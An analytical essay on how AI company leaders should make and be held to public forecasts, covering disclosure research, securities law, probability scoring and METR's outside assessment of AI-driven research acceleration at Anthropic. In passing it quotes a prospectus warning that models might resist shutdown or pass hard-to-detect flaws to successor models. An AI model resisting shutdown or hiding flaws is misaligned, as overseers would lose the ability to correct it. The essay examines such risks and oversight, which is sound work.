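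In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts and compared them to ways of helping a visitor who is looking for a place to eat in an unfamiliar town. A pure scientist offers facts about nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor goes. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers factual questions such as which restaurants are nearby. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant, and an honest broker hands over a guide to all of them. In politics, an issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, while an honest broker tries to widen it or make it clearer.

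Pielke thinks open advocacy is respectable, but he objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert claims to report only the science while using it to press for one choice. The temptation to do this is greatest when people disagree about values. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to live, so the facts about its path nearly settle what to do. But in a dispute about abortion, people want different things, and no fact about embryos will settle it. AI raises both kinds of question. Nobody wants a swarm of agents to take over the internet, but people can reasonably disagree about how many years of medical progress to give up to lower that risk.

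An AI executive can hardly be a pure scientist, since investors and ministers act on what he says and he gains or loses by it. He can be a science arbiter on narrow questions, such as how often a model completes a test attack, if someone else can repeat the measurement. To be an honest broker, he would have to present options that would hurt his own company, including a ban on its main product, as fairly as the rest. Pielke thought even disinterested individuals would struggle to do this, and preferred committees whose members disagree. The remaining role, issue advocate, describes Amodei well in his September essay, because he argued openly for one course of action.

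Pielke's four roles are for experts who advise decision-makers, but the head of an AI laboratory is a decision-maker himself. When he forecasts what AI will do by 2028, he also owes readers some account of what he intends to do, and none of the four roles requires that.

### Why insiders should speak

People who build AI know things about it that outsiders don't, so the simplest rule, that they stop making public forecasts about AI, would keep that knowledge out of public forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration shows up only when those models are counted.

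Staying silent about a forecast also affects what other people believe. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared forecasts that the oil company's own scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged 63% to 83% of them accurate. In public, the company had stressed how uncertain the science was. According to Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*, a group of experts advising California on AI in 2025 similarly concluded from the tobacco and energy industries that companies with private data can leave everyone else badly informed.

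This argument only supports speaking about what insiders know. Amodei can still urge governments to act on competition law or relations with China, but on those subjects he speaks as a well-informed citizen.

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei set out his own rules for speaking by explaining why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI. He wrote that companies that dwell on the benefits can look like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the dangers. He thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for promoting what one owns. He disliked leaders who talk like prophets, and he wanted to avoid the associations of science fiction. He also thought that talking about risks could change more, because the risks depended on what people did, while market forces would probably deliver most of the benefits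 anyway.

He then wrote a long essay about the benefits, because he thought people also needed something to hope for. He forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. About six weeks later, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had already invested $4 billion before he wrote the essay, so the timing is weak evidence that he was promoting his own financial interests.

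A more basic weakness of Amodei's rules is that a company can avoid looking like a propagandist by saying less, but this doesn't help readers judge what it does say. His argument about leverage is also a rule for choosing topics by their effect, so someone who judged his outlook by how often Anthropic mentioned danger would think him gloomier than he is. Because he stated the rule, readers can allow for it.

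### Disclosing a stake

Disclosure is the least demanding norm. An author tells readers what he stands to gain, and they decide how much to discount what he says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) tested whether this works. Students looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and guessed how much money was inside. Each guesser first got advice from another student who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the students whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about this incentive.

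| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, with no disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers who knew that the other student would learn of their conflict of interest raised their advice by another $4. The students who learned of it discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, so their guesses still rose by $1.33. They earned less than students who knew nothing about the conflict, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, as in the model of biased reporting, or may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned.

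The same researchers found the effect again in 2011, using house prices instead of coins. Others found conditions in which disclosure works better. In an experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), disclosure reduced bias when listeners could pay to punish an adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decline the payment that created the conflict, and more of them did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. The weaker part of disclosure may be how readers respond to it. In a trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which peer reviewers would see the authors' conflicts of interest. Reviewers who saw them rated the papers about the same as those who didn't.

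Unlike the students with the jars, an AI executive has a stake that everyone already knows about, so disclosing it adds little. Disclosure helps more when readers wouldn't guess the stake, as with Coxon's shares in his previous employer, and most when the author can still get rid of it. Authors should disclose their interests anyway, because telling readers less would hardly help those who discount a forecast too little. But declaring an interest doesn't make a forecast more reliable.

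### What American law asks of a forecast

Investors are the one audience with a legal right to sue over a misleading forecast. In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection, because managers who fear lawsuits tend not to publish forecasts. Investors usually can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

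Congress withheld this "safe harbour" from initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Judges still apply an older doctrine to these sales, which protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The sellers had written that they believed the casino would earn enough to repay the debt, but they had also given specific reasons why it might not. The doctrine does not protect sellers who give only vague warnings or who warn of something that has already happened. In 1996 a judge compared the latter to telling a fellow hiker to watch out for a ditch when the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

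The Supreme Court ruled on statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and had written in documents for a share sale that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes the speaker has a proper basis for it. If Omnicare's managers had never asked a lawyer, or if their lawyers had told them the opposite, leaving that out could have made the statement misleading. They didn't have to list every fact on the other side, because investors know opinions involve weighing evidence.

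Suppose an AI company writes in its prospectus, "We believe AI will do most office work within 18 months." If the managers believe this and have looked into the matter, they are probably not liable even if the forecast proves wrong. But if their head of research had told them it would take ten years, they could be liable under *Omnicare*.

Anthropic avoided most problems of this kind by writing about what could happen. Its October prospectus is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown". It also warns that if its models build their successors, they could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*,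 the company says it can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that its rivals will adopt similar ones. By not calling its safeguards adequate, Anthropic avoided expressing an opinion about them that a court could find misleading.

Anthropic also warned readers about at least some dangers that had already materialised. NDTV Profit mentions the company's account of Chinese state-backed hackers who used its coding tool against about 30 targets in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do.

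The warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives expect. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many different risks. Such warnings help protect the company in court, and nobody has to attach a probability to them. Hubinger's ">10%" is therefore more informative about one employee's beliefs than any "could" in the filing. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions extinction only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company, which is the opposite of the fault Burry would look for. The law encourages companies to mention everything and commit themselves to very little.

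Most public forecasts about AI fall outside these rules. An essay isn't a prospectus, and a worker who retrains because of a newspaper interview can't sue as an investor. Anthropic has been listed since November, so it can now claim the safe harbour for many of its new forecasts. Any author can still apply the reasoning of *Omnicare* by asking what a reader would assume a forecast was based on, such as the model published with *AI 2027*.

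### Keeping the forecast apart from the request

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning then working for Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. Marcus points out in *Promises are cheap* that the number of radiologists has kept growing and that some places are short of them. Hinton's advice also assumed that hospitals needed radiologists only to read scans. Even if AI had become better at that by 2021, hospitals might still have needed radiologists to talk to patients, perform procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. If he had stated the forecast and the advice separately, listeners could have noticed the assumption.

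Scientists sometimes avoid making recommendations because they fear losing credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens by showing 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on emissions from coal power stations. The experiment suggests that experts can make some recommendations without losing the public's trust. It doesn't show that they deserve that trust, because an expert who wants a policy might slant a forecast without readers noticing.

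Some philosophers doubt that anyone can completely separate prediction from advocacy. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, an engineer who declares that a model "can't take over a network" has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid this judgement by reporting a probability and letting others decide whether it is high enough. That removes the judgement from the final statement, but someone still has to decide which tests to run and when to stop.

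An author can at least put the forecast and the appeal in different places and say how one depends on the other. Lifland and colleagues stated the dependence when they urged a pause "if" a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027. But they put the forecast and the appeal next to each other at the top of the same post, so a reader who distrusted the appeal might well have stopped before reaching the calculations.

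### Publishing probabilities and scoring them

Jeffrey's solution requires authors to publish numbers, and readers can learn from the numbers only if someone later scores them. If no one does, a field can go decades without improving. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

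Institutions can check their forecasts against outcomes if they choose to. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) graded 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, in which analysts had expressed likelihood as numerical probabilities or in terms that could be converted into them. The forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. The analysts were forecasting what foreign governments and armed groups would do, so they had little power to bring the events about.

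An AI company can influence whether its forecast comes true, and it can also choose what counts as success. OpenAI may have judged its research intern fairly, but it made the forecast, worked to fulfill it and judged the result. The norm works for an actor only if somebody else judges the outcome against wording fixed in advance. The actor should also give separate probabilities for what will happen if it presses on and if it holds back. Otherwise it would be marked down for deciding, perhaps wisely, to delay a dangerous model.

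Lifland and colleagues come closest to following this norm, since they published a distribution and then admitted how unlikely METR's result was under it. Amodei gave no number that could be scored in his estimate about the swarm of agents.

### Saying what one will do

If an author can act on a forecast, readers can reasonably ask what he will do if it comes true. His answer completes the forecast and helps readers judge whether he takes it seriously. An author who expects a catastrophe but plans to change nothing should explain why.

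Anthropic has given different audiences different answers about whether it would slow down or stop. Amodei wrote in his second essay that "we would stop" if the company believed AI could not be built safely. On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. These statements don't strictly conflict, since Anthropic might refuse to slow down alone for an ordinary risk and still stop if it thought safety was impossible. But an investor who read the prospectus and a worried citizen who read the essay would expect different things from the company.

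A stated plan is useful only if readers can tell when it changes. When Anthropic dropped its promise about defining its fourth safety level, its main list of revisions didn't mention the change. Obsolete later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked on the same page, did discuss it. Few readers read marked-up policies, so a company that drops a promise should say so as prominently as it made the promise.

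Actors have good reasons to keep some plans private. Rivals can exploit published plans, and circumstances may change so much that keeping to a plan would do harm. Publishing a threshold can also bias how it is measured. A company that has promised to take burdensome steps once AI doubles the speed of its research has a reason to measure the speed-up as 1.9 times, so someone without that incentive should do the measuring.

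### Outside checks

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be "independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting". They want several such bodies in universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, partly because forecasters and AI companies share social circles and may make the same mistakes. They give two examples of what can go wrong. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. In the other example, the model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released.

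Sarma and colleagues' own work isn't fully independent by this standard, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. Access is a larger difficulty, since, as they point out, the best evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research belongs to the companies. A completely independent body may have nothing useful to measure unless the companies let it in, and then it depends on their goodwill.

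METR accepted the second position when it examined Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR is funded by donations and that its report appeared on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

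METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR compared the two rates in several ways.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
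| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's doubts: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

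METR also guessed that about 80% of the present acceleration was due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, the AI Futures Project's figure. The same calculation with 1.4 gives only 1.3. Interviews were consistent with the scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence. In its earlier experiment, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

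Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. According to 凤凰网, the rising test scores are public, but the evidence that extra computing power didn't cause the rise is not, and there is much less public support for the 80%. These cuts were unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, had stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing further important to its conclusions had been cut.

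Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive. The first reason is a serious one for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but readers can't tell how much of the cutting was done for commercial reasons. Zvi relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let officials see the evidence without giving it to rivals. Sarma and colleagues propose sharing such data with regulators or a trusted consortium.

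There are some signs that METR reached its own conclusions. Zvi reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also published a review which found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR's review of a later Anthropic report shows most clearly what an outside check can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above two also seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.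 KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The reasoning in *Omnicare* helps here, although its rule doesn't govern a risk report, which isn't a prospectus. Anthropic's sentence matched its best estimate, and a speaker needn't mention every fact on the other side. But the sentence left out Anthropic's own doubt about the claim, which a reader would have wanted to know about. No outsider could have discovered this doubt from the public version. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see both versions.

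### What reporters can add

Authors who ignore these norms still depend on journalists to reach the public. After the Financial Times published Suleyman's 18-month forecast, Marcus asked newspapers to report such speakers' conflicts of interest and past predictions, and to seek independent opinions more often. His examples include Elon Musk, who promised a million robotaxis in 2020.

Marcus's list of Musk's and Hinton's misses isn't a fair track record, however, because an admirer could list their successes instead. A fair record would include every dated forecast the person made over some period, and few newspapers have one. Independent opinions have limits too, because an outsider with no shares may also know nothing about the unreleased models. And if trained peer reviewers don't adjust for a declared conflict of interest, newspaper readers may not either.

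Reporters can still add one sentence saying that Microsoft sells AI tools to offices, that Suleyman gave no probability, and that his deadline falls in August 2027. The editor can put the date in a diary and report afterwards what happened.
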